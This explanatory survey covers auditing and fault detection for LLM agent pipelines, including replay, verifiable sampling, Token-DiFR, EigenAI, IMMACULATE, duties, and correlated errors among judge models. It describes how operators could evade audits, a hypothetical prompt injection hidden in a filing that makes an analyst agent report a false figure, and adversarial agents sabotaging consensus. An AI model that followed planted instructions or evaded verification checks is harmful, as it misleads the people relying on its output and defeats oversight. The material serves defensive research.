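PeerReview audits a node by replaying its logged inputs on a trusted copy, which is safe only if a correct node always does the same thing in the same situation. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) calls this the deterministic-participant assumption and notes that the correctness proofs of several classical protocols, including Castro and Liskov's, rely on it. In its example, two agents notice a disk filling up. One proposes deleting a temporary directory and the other proposes clearing a cache. Both actions may be safe, but a check for identical outputs would treat them as a disagreement.

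An auditor who reruns the analyst from the revenue-note pipeline has a similar problem. The logged reply may read "Revenue grew by 15%" and the new one "Growth was 15%", but this difference doesn't prove that any agent was at fault. The auditor must either remove the causes of such differences or work out how much difference to allow.

### Why the same prompt gives different text

A language model scores the candidates for each token, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. A common method adds a random number to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. A setting called the temperature controls how much the random numbers count. The generator that supplies these numbers produces the same sequence from the same seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them.

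At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, but the output can still vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

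A graphics processor (GPU) handles several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is small, the GPU may split each long sum among several cores to keep them all busy. This changes the order of addition, which slightly shifts the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then change too because each token depends on the ones before it.

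The server would produce the same results if it were given the same set of requests. But the analyst's log does not contain the other customers' requests. In PeerReview's terms, those requests are an input that nobody logged, and an auditor could not reasonably ask to see them.

The operator of a hosted service may also change how a model runs by moving it to different GPUs, updating the software, or quantising it (storing its numbers with fewer bits to save money). Some changes are mistakes, such as a bug at Anthropic that Karvonen and colleagues say went undetected for weeks. The bug kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts.

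### Making random choices checkable

In 2009, Backes and colleagues dealt with randomness in ordinary programs. Putting the seed in the log would let anyone who audits the log predict the node's future choices. If an internet provider billed customers by sampling their traffic, for example, customers who audited its log could work out when the next sample was due and hold back their traffic until it had passed. Letting the node pick a new seed after each audit is no better, because it could pick one that suits it.

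Their method, CSAR, works in three steps:

1. The node and its witnesses each choose a random number and send a hash of it. They reveal the numbers only after everyone has committed, and combine them into a starting value s₀. This value is random if at least one of them is honest.
2. The node has a function f that anyone can compute but only the node can reverse, using a secret key. It calculates s₁ = f⁻¹(s₀), then s₂ = f⁻¹(s₁), and so on.
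3. The node logs each sᵢ and uses its hash, rᵢ = H(sᵢ), as the random number.

An auditor checks that f(sᵢ) = sᵢ₋₁ and recomputes the hash. Only one value of sᵢ passes, so the node cannot choose its random numbers. Nobody without the key can compute the next one. The full design also inserts an extra hash at regular intervals, which the security proof needs. On 2009 computers, generating a number took about 19 microseconds and checking it about 6.

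The same danger exists with language models. An operator who wanted the analyst to report 12% could try one seed after another until it did, and then log only the last run. A joint coin toss would prevent this, as would letting the customer choose the seed. But CSAR only makes the random choices repeatable. The rest of the program still has to be deterministic, and language models usually aren't, because of rounding.

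### Forcing identical outputs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to use GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small Qwen model, with about 61.5% overhead. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, reduced the overhead to about 34%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a major model whose developers built such routines for both training and use, with negligible overhead when generating text.

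Deterministic serving modes do not yet work for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested those of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, in two configurations each. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of test, including when the server split a prompt into different pieces or reused earlier work. An honest operator using one of these modes could therefore fail an exact audit. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons, and they support it with machine-checked proofs.

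*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) presents an accountable protocol that relies on reruns producing identical outputs. The customer's request specifies the model, the exact software, the type of GPU and the seed. The operator runs the model, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes the receipt with an encrypted copy of both. Anyone may challenge the result within a fixed period. If someone does, a committee of verifiers reruns the request inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove what program they are running. If fewer than two thirds of the committee get the same bytes as the operator, the operator loses its deposit.

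In tests with 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with H100 GPUs, all 10,000 runs matched, and the added delay was about 1.8%. No outputs matched between an H100 and the older A100. The researchers also found mismatches caused by faulty memory, which they fixed by turning on error correction. As in PeerReview, an auditor could not tell an operator with a bad memory chip from one who cheats.

Most results never need a rerun if the threat of one is enough. Suppose an operator gains G by cheating, loses a deposit S if challenged, and faces a challenge with probability p. Its expected gain is

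(1 − p)G − pS

which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + S). With a gain of $1,000 and a deposit of $99,000, challenging just over 1% of results is enough. This assumes that every challenge of a false result succeeds. One honest verifier can detect a mismatch, but punishing the right party requires at least two thirds of the verifiers' combined deposits to be in honest hands.

### Allowing for small differences

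Exact matching is impractical if the auditor and the operator have different GPUs or software. With Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, the auditor tolerates some differences and measures their size. The auditor needs the model's weights, the prompt, the reply and the seed, and runs the prompt and the whole reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. The copy predicts each token from the operator's text up to that point, so an early difference does not distort the rest of the comparison.

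For each position, the auditor works out which token t̂ the trusted copy would have chosen under the same seed, and compares it with the token t* in the reply:

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

Here ℓ is a token's score, g is the random number that the seed assigns to it, and T is the temperature. If the tokens are the same, δ is zero. If the auditor's totals are 9.41 for "rose" and 9.39 for "grew", and the reply contains "grew", then δ is 0.02 and rounding is a likely explanation. Rounding is a much less likely explanation for a δ of 5. The auditor averages δ over many tokens and compares that average with those from known honest runs on various GPUs.

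Over 98% of tokens match exactly when the operator is honest. Karvonen and colleagues then made deliberate changes to see how many tokens it takes to detect them. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered setup scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested:

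| What was changed | 1 token | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.569 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model quantised to 4 bits | 0.528 | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens quantised to 8 bits | 0.511 | 0.832 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.501 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.769 |

The method detects 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. If the auditor may wrongly accuse at most 1% of honest batches, the corresponding figure is 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. The small temperature change is hard to detect because the honest runs came from different GPUs and varied more. When the auditor used the same GPUs and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

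This is evidence about how an operator runs a model, but it is weak evidence about any one word. If someone had replaced the analyst's 15 with 12, the 12 might well get a very high δ. But even in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the auditor's settings excluded four or five tokens in every 10,000. One odd token in the revenue note would therefore be a reason to investigate, but not proof.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five public services that host Llama 3.1 8B, using about half a million tokens from each at temperature zero. Groq's and SiliconFlow's results were consistent with the versions they advertised, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. An auditor therefore has to agree with the operator on both the model and the prompt format before treating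 a difference as a fault. If audits only cover requests at temperature zero, a dishonest operator could also run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check for networks where strangers run models for each other. Each operator signs a commitment to the model's internal values, and randomly chosen verifiers recompute those values, with a tolerance for rounding. A lazy verifier could approve everything without recomputing anything, so verifiers must commit to their own values before learning which positions they must reveal. An operator who thinks a verdict is wrong can appeal once to a new group of verifiers. The design assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest, but not necessarily most of those in any one group.

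Wang and colleagues put the computing time for a check at about 1% of the time needed to generate the text, because a model can read a finished text all at once but has to write it one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues say that reading is usually three to five times as fast as writing, which would put the figure at 20% to 33%. They also point out that an operator could get around checks that rely only on internal values by writing any text it liked, running it through the right model, and reporting the genuine values. To prevent this, the verifiers must also check that the model would have chosen those tokens.

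### Auditing a closed model

None of these methods lets a customer check a model whose weights are secret. In principle, the operator could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right model, which the customer could check without seeing the weights, but producing such a proof is still slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that one inference of a large model and its proof took about 13.9 hours, although the proof covered only five of the calculation's 163 parts. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

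*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by requiring proofs for only a few randomly chosen replies. The operator first publishes a hash that commits it to a particular model. With each reply, it commits to the scores from which it chose the tokens. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and demands a proof only after receiving the replies. The operator must then prove how far its scores were from those of the committed model at full precision. Rounding by an honest operator produces small distances, while a quantised or substitute model produces large ones more often.

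Suppose the operator cheats on 10% of requests, and the test catches only 1% of the replies it cheated on. Each audit then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of catching it. The probability that it escapes N audits is 0.999^N, and for 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05:

N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

The number of audits needed does not depend on how many requests the service handles, so 3,000 are enough even for a service that answers billions a day. The auditor needs more if the operator cheats less often, and about 30,000 if the operator cheats on only 1% of requests.

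The calculation also assumes that the test never flags an honest reply. Guo, Qu and colleagues estimate that it flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest replies. To protect honest operators, they would tolerate up to three flagged replies in a day's 3,000 audits. Under this rule, the chance of catching the operator in the example falls from 95% to about 35% a day, though the operator is still almost certain to be caught within a month.

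In their experiments, the actual detection rates were higher than 1%. The test flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of replies when the operator quantised the model to 8 bits, and 42% to 99% when it substituted a smaller model. Proving a reply took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, but recording the scores slowed the service by at most 1%. The proofs in these experiments relied on a trusted execution environment.

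The method targets operators who cheat to save money, and assumes they do so on at least 10% of requests. It would almost certainly miss an operator who tampered with the revenue note and nothing else. A customer who suspected that reply could request a proof of it, but the test would probably not flag the reply even if the operator had used an 8-bit version of the model.

| Method | Reported cost | What it relies on |
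|---|---|---|
| EigenAI | 1.8% more delay, and a full rerun by a committee for each challenge | Same type of GPU, trusted hardware, two thirds of deposits in honest hands |
| Token-DiFR | No extra work for the operator, and one pass over each audited reply | Access to the weights, seed and sampling method, and many tokens |
| VeriLLM | About 1% of the cost of generation for each check | Access to the weights, and an honest majority of all verifiers |
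| IMMACULATE | At most 1% of the service's capacity, and 400 to 900 times the generation time for each proof | An operator that cheats often to save money and can't recognise the auditor, and trusted hardware in the version tested |

In a dispute over a single reply, only exact replay gives the kind of proof that PeerReview does. For checking whether a supplier generally runs the open model it advertises, Token-DiFR takes less compute and does not require both sides to use the same hardware.

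### What does a passed check establish?

When a reply passes an exact replay, the auditor knows that the declared model produced this text from this prompt, seed and settings. In the revenue-note pipeline, that would show that the analyst's operator had not secretly used a cheaper model or edited the reply before signing it.

Rerunning the model would not show that the prompt was right, so an analyst agent that was wrongly given the subsidiary's filing would still pass, as it does under PeerReview. Agents that use tools have the same problem. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of calls to outside services, which would show what a database returned but not whether it returned the correct filing.

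A failed check has limits too, because the change it detects may not have caused the mistake. If the operator quantised the analyst's model, it broke its promise, but the full model might have made the same mistake. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 95% of tokens often stayed the same even when the setup was slightly wrong.

Finally, suppose the analyst had the right filing and ran on the declared model, but mistook the rise of 12 million for a percentage. The analyst passes the audit because the reference implementation is the model itself, just as a PeerReview node passes when its reference program has the same bug. It passes whether the model makes this mistake every time or only with one seed in a thousand. Qin and colleagues state that their definition of determinism does not require the output to be correct.

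## Is a wrong answer a protocol violation?

An analyst agent that misreads a rise of 12 million as a rise of 12% can pass an exact rerun, because the rerun produces the same wrong figure. An investor may still lose money on that figure. An accountable protocol can hold the agent responsible only if the wrong answer counts as a fault.

A wrong answer given without malice could still be a protocol violation, because Byzantine faults include accidents, such as the hardware failures and misconfigured machines that Haeberlen and colleagues list. Their witnesses expose a server that promises more storage than it has, without having to determine whether the cause is a greedy owner or a failing memory chip.

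The analogy fails because a fault is a departure from a specification. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note in *The Fault Detection Problem* that general faults, unlike crashes, can be defined only in reference to an algorithm. A node that has stopped has crashed, whatever its program was for, but a message containing "12%" can be called correct or faulty only once someone has specified what the node should have sent.

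### What is an agent supposed to do?

A developer could take the model itself as the specification. The analyst then commits a fault only if its operator swaps the model or edits the output, and every mistake the model makes counts as correct behaviour.

The developer could instead specify "report the company's revenue growth correctly". This covers every error that matters to the reader, but to apply it, an auditor must work out the growth rate, including deciding which filing and revenue figure to use. For a long research task, the auditor would have to redo the research.

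A list of narrower rules, such as "copy figures unchanged", avoids both problems. A program can check each rule against the record, but an agent can obey every rule and still give a wrong answer.

Designers of classical systems face this choice less often, since programmers have usually written and tested a node's program for its job. Even so, a program can run faithfully and still give the wrong result. In *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen and colleagues consider a customer whose software fails on a rented machine. The cause may be a bug in the software or a fault in the machine. If a replay reproduces the failure, it clears the provider, and the customer is responsible for the bug. Similarly, if an exact rerun of the analyst reproduced the wrong figure, it would clear the company that hosts the model, and whoever chose that model and wrote its instructions would be responsible for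 the error.

### The letter and the spirit of a rule

PeerReview can enforce only the rules that a protocol states. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a storage network whose users each declare how much space they will contribute. If the protocol accepts zero, a user who declares zero and stores everything on other people's disks has broken no rule, so no detector can expose that user. If the protocol sets a minimum, the detector can expose anyone who refuses to store that much.

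Their protocol for lending storage has a similar gap. It can deadlock, with every node waiting for another. Adding fault detection does not help, because correct nodes can get stuck too. The designers first have to change the protocol so that a node can cause a deadlock only by breaking a rule.

This would work well for the checker in the revenue-note pipeline. If its instructions say "review the note", a glance arguably satisfies them. If they instead say "recompute every growth rate from the filing and attach the result to your approval", an approval with no result attached visibly violates them, so skipping the recomputation no longer goes unnoticed.

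A lazy checker could still copy the 12% from the note and attach it. An auditor who redoes the calculation will catch this if the filing was the right one, because the result is 15%. If the filing was the subsidiary's, recomputing also gives 12%, so the messages do not show whether the checker copied the figure or computed it.

### Faithful work on false inputs

Other nodes cannot easily check what a node reports about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues mention a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. To detect this, an auditor would need further information, such as readings from nearby stations or a satellite image.

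The revenue note depends on an outside report, the company's filing. If the filing misstates revenue, all four agents can do their work properly and still publish a wrong growth rate. Their logs would look the same as if the filing were correct. Only another source, such as a later correction by the company, would reveal the error.

Someone may also plant a false input deliberately. Suppose the filing contains a hidden instruction for any AI system that reads it to report growth of 12%. The analyst may follow it, because a language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text. The analyst is then correct by the standard of an accountable virtual machine, since the reference model follows the same instruction when it reads the same filing. If an attacker breaks into an ordinary node and replaces its program, the node departs from its specification, which a replay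 can detect. The hidden instruction causes no such departure, and the person who planted it is not a participant with a log to audit.

A narrower rule would work better here, such as requiring the analyst to calculate every growth rate from figures it cites. Because 12% does not follow from 80 and 92 million, the analyst would break this rule regardless of why it wrote the number.

But suppose the planted document is a complete counterfeit, with revenue of 50 and 56 million under the parent company's name. The analyst has then done the arithmetic correctly and followed the rule. Du and Chen use "conduit" for an agent that faithfully passes on what it received, so that a verdict can distinguish the agent that introduced an error from those that transmitted it. The retriever might be at fault if its instructions told it to accept filings only from the regulator's website. Otherwise, no agent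 in the pipeline has broken a rule.

### More errors than the protocol allows

With Byzantine fault tolerance, a system of seven nodes can tolerate at most two faulty ones. Operators can stay within this limit more easily if they repair faulty nodes promptly, and Haeberlen and colleagues suggest using fault detection to help them do so.

Now let seven agents answer the same question, each wrong on 20% of tasks, independently of the others. If X is the number of wrong agents, then

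P(X > 2) = 1 − 0.8⁷ − 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶ − 21 × 0.2² × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.148

The bound therefore fails on about 15% of tasks, although nobody has compromised any of the agents.

The consequences are usually milder than those of an attack. Byzantine fault tolerance has to allow for faulty nodes that conspire, whereas agents that err independently tend to give different wrong answers. If the group accepts an answer only when five of the seven agents give it, it accepts a wrong answer only when five agents make the same mistake. Five or more are wrong on only 0.5% of tasks, and even then their answers may differ. So in most of the 15% of tasks, the group fails to agree on any answer. This depends on the errors being independent, which is doubtful if the agents run on the same model.

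Expelling the agents that erred does not restore the bound. PeerReview can make exposure permanent because a correct node never gives grounds for it. A pipeline that expelled an agent permanently for one wrong answer would soon have no agents left. After 20 tasks, the chance that all seven agents have been wrong at least once is 92%.

Expelling one agent without replacing it makes matters worse. Six agents can tolerate only one fault, and more than one of the six is wrong on 34% of tasks. If the operator brings in a replacement that errs as often as the others, the figure returns to 15%. Lowering the error rate does help. With seven agents that are each wrong on 10% of tasks, more than two are wrong on only 2.6%, but this requires a better model, better instructions or an easier task. Restoring the original program often repairs a faulty node, but it doesn't fix an agent that made an honest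 error, because that agent was already running as intended.

### When two signers disagree

If two agents give different answers to a question that has only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Their signatures prove that they disagree, but not which one is wrong.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov illustrate the problem with a sum. Two nodes must each send a number between 1 and 10 to a third, which must add them and report the total to a fourth. If the fourth node receives 23, at least one of the other three is faulty, because the total cannot exceed 20. Either a sender sent too large a number or the third node reported a wrong total. If the fourth node instead receives a wrong total of 19, it has no reason to suspect anyone.

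They prove that no detector can handle a fault if everything the correct nodes could learn also fits a history in which the suspects are innocent. More evidence can sometimes show who is at fault. For example, if the third node produces signed messages containing 5 and 7, those messages prove that it is faulty.

Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, designs a penalty system for supply chains that takes this limit seriously. Companies sign claims about goods, such as where a batch was or how large it was, and each puts up a deposit. Anyone who finds two claims that cannot both be true can publish them as proof of a contradiction. But the system confiscates a deposit in only two situations:

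- **Self-contradiction.** One company signed two claims that exclude each other, such as two locations for the same batch at the same time.
- **Impossible quantities.** One company's own claims show more material coming out of a process than went in.

If two companies contradict each other, the system passes the evidence to people outside it and penalises nobody. Cochinescu rejects the rule of blaming whoever wrote second. Under that rule, if a sender understated a delivery and an honest receiver then reported the true amount, the receiver would lose its deposit.

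Similarly, when one company reports that a batch's condition has improved, the system does not treat the two claims alone as proof of a fault, because an authorised treatment that the observer never saw might explain the improvement.

In a simulation with synthetic data, the system penalised self-contradiction 52 times and impossible quantities 7 times. It left 11 disputes between companies undecided, and no honest company lost its deposit. Cochinescu acknowledges that the system cannot detect a company whose lies are consistent with each other.

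Two analysts that read the same filing and sign different figures, 15% and 12%, are like the sender and the receiver. Blaming the later one would convict an analyst that had just corrected the other's mistake. The writer's change from 15% to 12% is more like an impossible quantity, because the writer acknowledged one figure and then sent another. If the writer was required to copy figures unchanged, its own record is enough to prove the violation.

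### The completeness barrier

Better rules would catch more errors, but Du and Chen prove that wherever rule-following agents can still make harmful mistakes, no set of rules can catch every harmful error without ever convicting an agent that followed the rules. They call this the completeness barrier.

The theorem concerns standards that an auditor can apply without knowing the correct answers, using only the record. The record consists of the agent's signed messages, the inputs available to it, and any required messages it failed to send. A standard is sound if it clears everything a rule-following agent could have written, and complete if it flags every wrong answer that caused the failure.

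Suppose the parent company's filing gives two versions of revenue. Total revenue rose from 80 to 92 million. Revenue from continuing operations, which leaves out a business the company is selling, rose from 75 to 84 million. The analyst's instructions say only "revenue". The analyst chooses the figures for continuing operations, cites the right page, copies both numbers exactly and correctly calculates growth of 12%. The editor wanted total revenue, which grew by 15%.

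No standard can be both sound and complete in this case. This analyst followed all its rules, so a sound standard has to clear it, but its wrong answer went into the note, so a complete standard has to flag it.

Soundness also protects careless agents. If one analyst weighed the two revenue figures and another used the first it saw, but they signed the same messages, the auditor has to clear both analysts.

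An auditor might accept some unfairness and flag honest errors too, as long as the standard still clears rule-followers whose answers are right. Du and Chen's second argument shows what this would take. Let t be a task, g(t) its correct answer and a any proposed answer. They construct a record K(t, a) in which a single agent answers a, with working that a rule-following agent could have produced, and the pipeline passes the answer on. A standard Φ that flags every harmful wrong answer and clears right ones then satisfies

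Φ flags K(t, a) exactly when a ≠ g(t)

Anyone unsure whether an answer is right could write up such a record and apply Φ to it, so applying Φ is at least as hard as checking answers to the task. Du and Chen state this result for standards that are both sound and complete. Their first argument already rules out such standards under the same conditions, but the proof of this result needs only the weaker requirement used here.

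How much the barrier matters depends on the task. The first argument follows almost directly from the definitions, and it matters because rule-following agents do make harmful mistakes. Under the second, the problem is as hard as checking an answer, which may be very easy. For example, a growth rate can be checked against two given figures with a calculator. A developer can then make the correct result one of the rules, so that a wrong result is a breach instead of an honest error. But checking whether the note used the kind of revenue its readers needed requires judgement about the readers.

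The barrier also applies only to auditors who rely solely on the record. If an auditor asks the editor and learns that the note should have covered total revenue, that information serves as an answer key, much as a satellite image does for the weather station.

Du and Chen choose to give up completeness. In their Audita system, an agent is culpable only if its own signed conduct breached one of its duties. An agent that complied may be named as a cause of the failure but is never found culpable. The Who&When labels reflect the opposite choice, since they can name an agent that broke no rule.

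If the verdict decides which company pays, a strong advantage of Du and Chen's approach is that a company can protect itself by following the agreed rules. But the approach finds nobody culpable for losses caused by honest errors, so the companies would have to agree separately on who bears those losses.

### Duties an auditor can check

Despite this barrier, developers can turn much of a task into duties, which are stated, checkable rules for how an agent must treat its inputs. In Du and Chen's two examples, an agent that combines other agents' answers must use a declared method, and an agent that solves a problem must submit the answer that its own working leads to. An auditor can check both duties without knowing the correct answer.

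Writing rules to check agents' answers is in some ways a return to an older approach. Haeberlen and colleagues compare PeerReview with CATS, a network storage service that detects faults by checking logs against a set of rules written for storage. PeerReview's reference implementations make such rules unnecessary. But a reference copy of a language model is little help in judging whether the model's answer is right, so developers of agent pipelines have to write rules.

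The table shows which duties would catch the errors in the revenue note.

| Error | Duty that catches it | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst took the rise for a percentage | Calculate growth by the stated formula | The analyst's inputs and its result |
| The retriever fetched the subsidiary's filing | Supply a filing for the company named in the request | The names in the request and on the filing |
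| The writer changed 15% to 12% | Copy figures unchanged | The analyst's signed message and the note |
| The checker approved the note without recomputing | Attach the recomputed figure to the approval | The approval and a fresh calculation |
| The analyst used revenue from continuing operations | None, unless the request says which revenue to use | |
| The company misstated its revenue | None within the pipeline | |

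The duties in the first four rows need only simple programs, although the checker can get around its duty by copying when the filing is wrong. If someone also edited the log to hide the writer's change, the auditor would first need the signatures to establish what the analyst sent.

Requiring the analyst to cite sources lets a program confirm that a figure appears on the cited page. But the figures for continuing operations appear there too, so this check can't establish whether the analyst chose the right ones. A person has to decide that, and the citation mainly saves them time.

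The duties that are easiest to check tend to catch mistakes that current models seldom make. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, most failures came from attaching a correct number to the wrong thing, such as another company or period, and few came from miscopying. Duties that specify what a figure refers to are therefore more useful than duties about copying. If the request names the company, the period, the unit and the type of revenue, a program can compare them with the labels in the filing. The analyst that chose continuing operations would then be in breach.

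Whoever writes the duties also influences who is found guilty. When Du and Chen held the causes of failures fixed and changed only the standard, the findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must be reported with the standard used to reach it. In a pipeline with several owners, the signed record should therefore include the duties in force when the run began, so that nobody can add a duty after the failure.

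## Can other models serve as witnesses?

Simple programs can check many duties, but they can't determine whether the analyst should have used total revenue or revenue from continuing operations. An operator could ask other language models to review such choices, much as PeerReview's witnesses audit a node. But a PeerReview witness compares outputs exactly, while a reviewing model gives an opinion, and neither a signature nor a rerun can prove that opinion right.

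The operator could ask several models and follow the majority. How much a majority proves depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

### What a lone dissenter reveals

Suppose three models answer a yes/no question, such as whether the analyst used the right kind of revenue. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and on this question two of them disagree with the third.

If the models err independently, the probability that one is wrong and two are right is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243. The probability that two are wrong and one is right is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. The dissenter is therefore wrong in 0.243 / (0.243 + 0.027) = 90% of such splits.

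Suppose each model errs 10% of the time, but two of them are copies that always err together. The third model alone is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and it alone is right with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. When it disagrees with the copies, it is therefore wrong half the time, so the disagreement is no evidence of which side is at fault. If the third model errs only 2% of the time, it is wrong in only about 16% of disagreements, and following the majority is usually a mistake.

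Shared errors also make agreement less convincing:

| Three models, each wrong 10% of the time | Lone dissenter is wrong | Unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All err independently | 90% | 0.14% |
| Two copies and one independent model | 50% | 1.2% |
| Three copies | They never disagree | 10% |

Shared faults matter less among PeerReview's witnesses than they would in a vote, because a single correct witness can prove a fault even if eight others are faulty and could have outvoted it.

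### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

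Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture shared more errors, but choosing models from different developers does not guarantee independence. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. The errors of more accurate models were also more similar, even across developers.

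Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers when it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A model acting as a witness could likewise clear an analyst whose mistake it shares or accuse one that is right.

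Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors cost a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The test had 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ̄, was 0.391, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

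n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Adding any number of similar judges would therefore never be worth three independent ones.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, so treating a unanimous verdict as proof would have been wrong about one time in eleven. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

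Some of the panel's models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and people disagreed strongly on a third of the pairs. But easier questions may not solve the problem. The panel's accuracy ranged from 69% to 93% across Kohli's tests, yet its nine judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes in all of them.

Engineers met the same difficulty long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities had written for a simple anti-missile system. Each program was right on more than 99% of a million random tests. Two or more programs failed together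 on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages, using various models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped, since the average program failed 387 times in a million tests, while a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times on average.

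Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, if the instructions specify only "revenue", three models reviewing the revenue note may all interpret it as revenue from continuing operations, as the analyst did.

Running one model under several sets of instructions gives less independence than using several models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed. The choice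 of models mattered much more than the wording of the prompt. A checker's approval is therefore weak evidence that the analyst was right if both run on the same model.

Some designs still assume that agents err independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a majority of five agents, each wrong 5% of the time, is wrong 0.11% of the time. If the five agents always erred together, the majority would still be wrong 5% of the time.

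### Can a group of agents agree?

Witnesses that give opinions must also agree on a verdict, and some of them may be hostile. The results of three experiments on agreement seem to conflict about how many bad agents a group can tolerate.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. The agents exchanged proposals for up to 50 rounds, stopping early if two thirds of them voted to. With no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 75.4% of its runs, but in only 59.1% when its instructions warned that some agents might be malicious.

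Berdoz and colleagues then took a group of eight honest agents and added one to four agents instructed to prevent agreement. Even one made the success rate fall sharply. The honest agents usually ran out of time rather than settling on a bad number. With four hostile agents, the game could not stop early unless all eight honest agents voted to stop or a hostile agent voted with the honest ones.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) restored agreement in a similar game by adding a filter from classical consensus research. If the group may contain B hostile agents, each honest agent discards the B highest and B lowest proposals before choosing its next number. In one set of runs with 15 honest agents and two hostile ones, the group agreed in one run out of ten without the filter and in all ten with it.

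The filter was well suited to these attackers, which had instructions to push the numbers towards the extremes and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range. The game was also easier to win than the earlier one because the honest agents only had to end with the same number. They did not have to vote to stop, and the number did not have to be one that an honest agent had started with.

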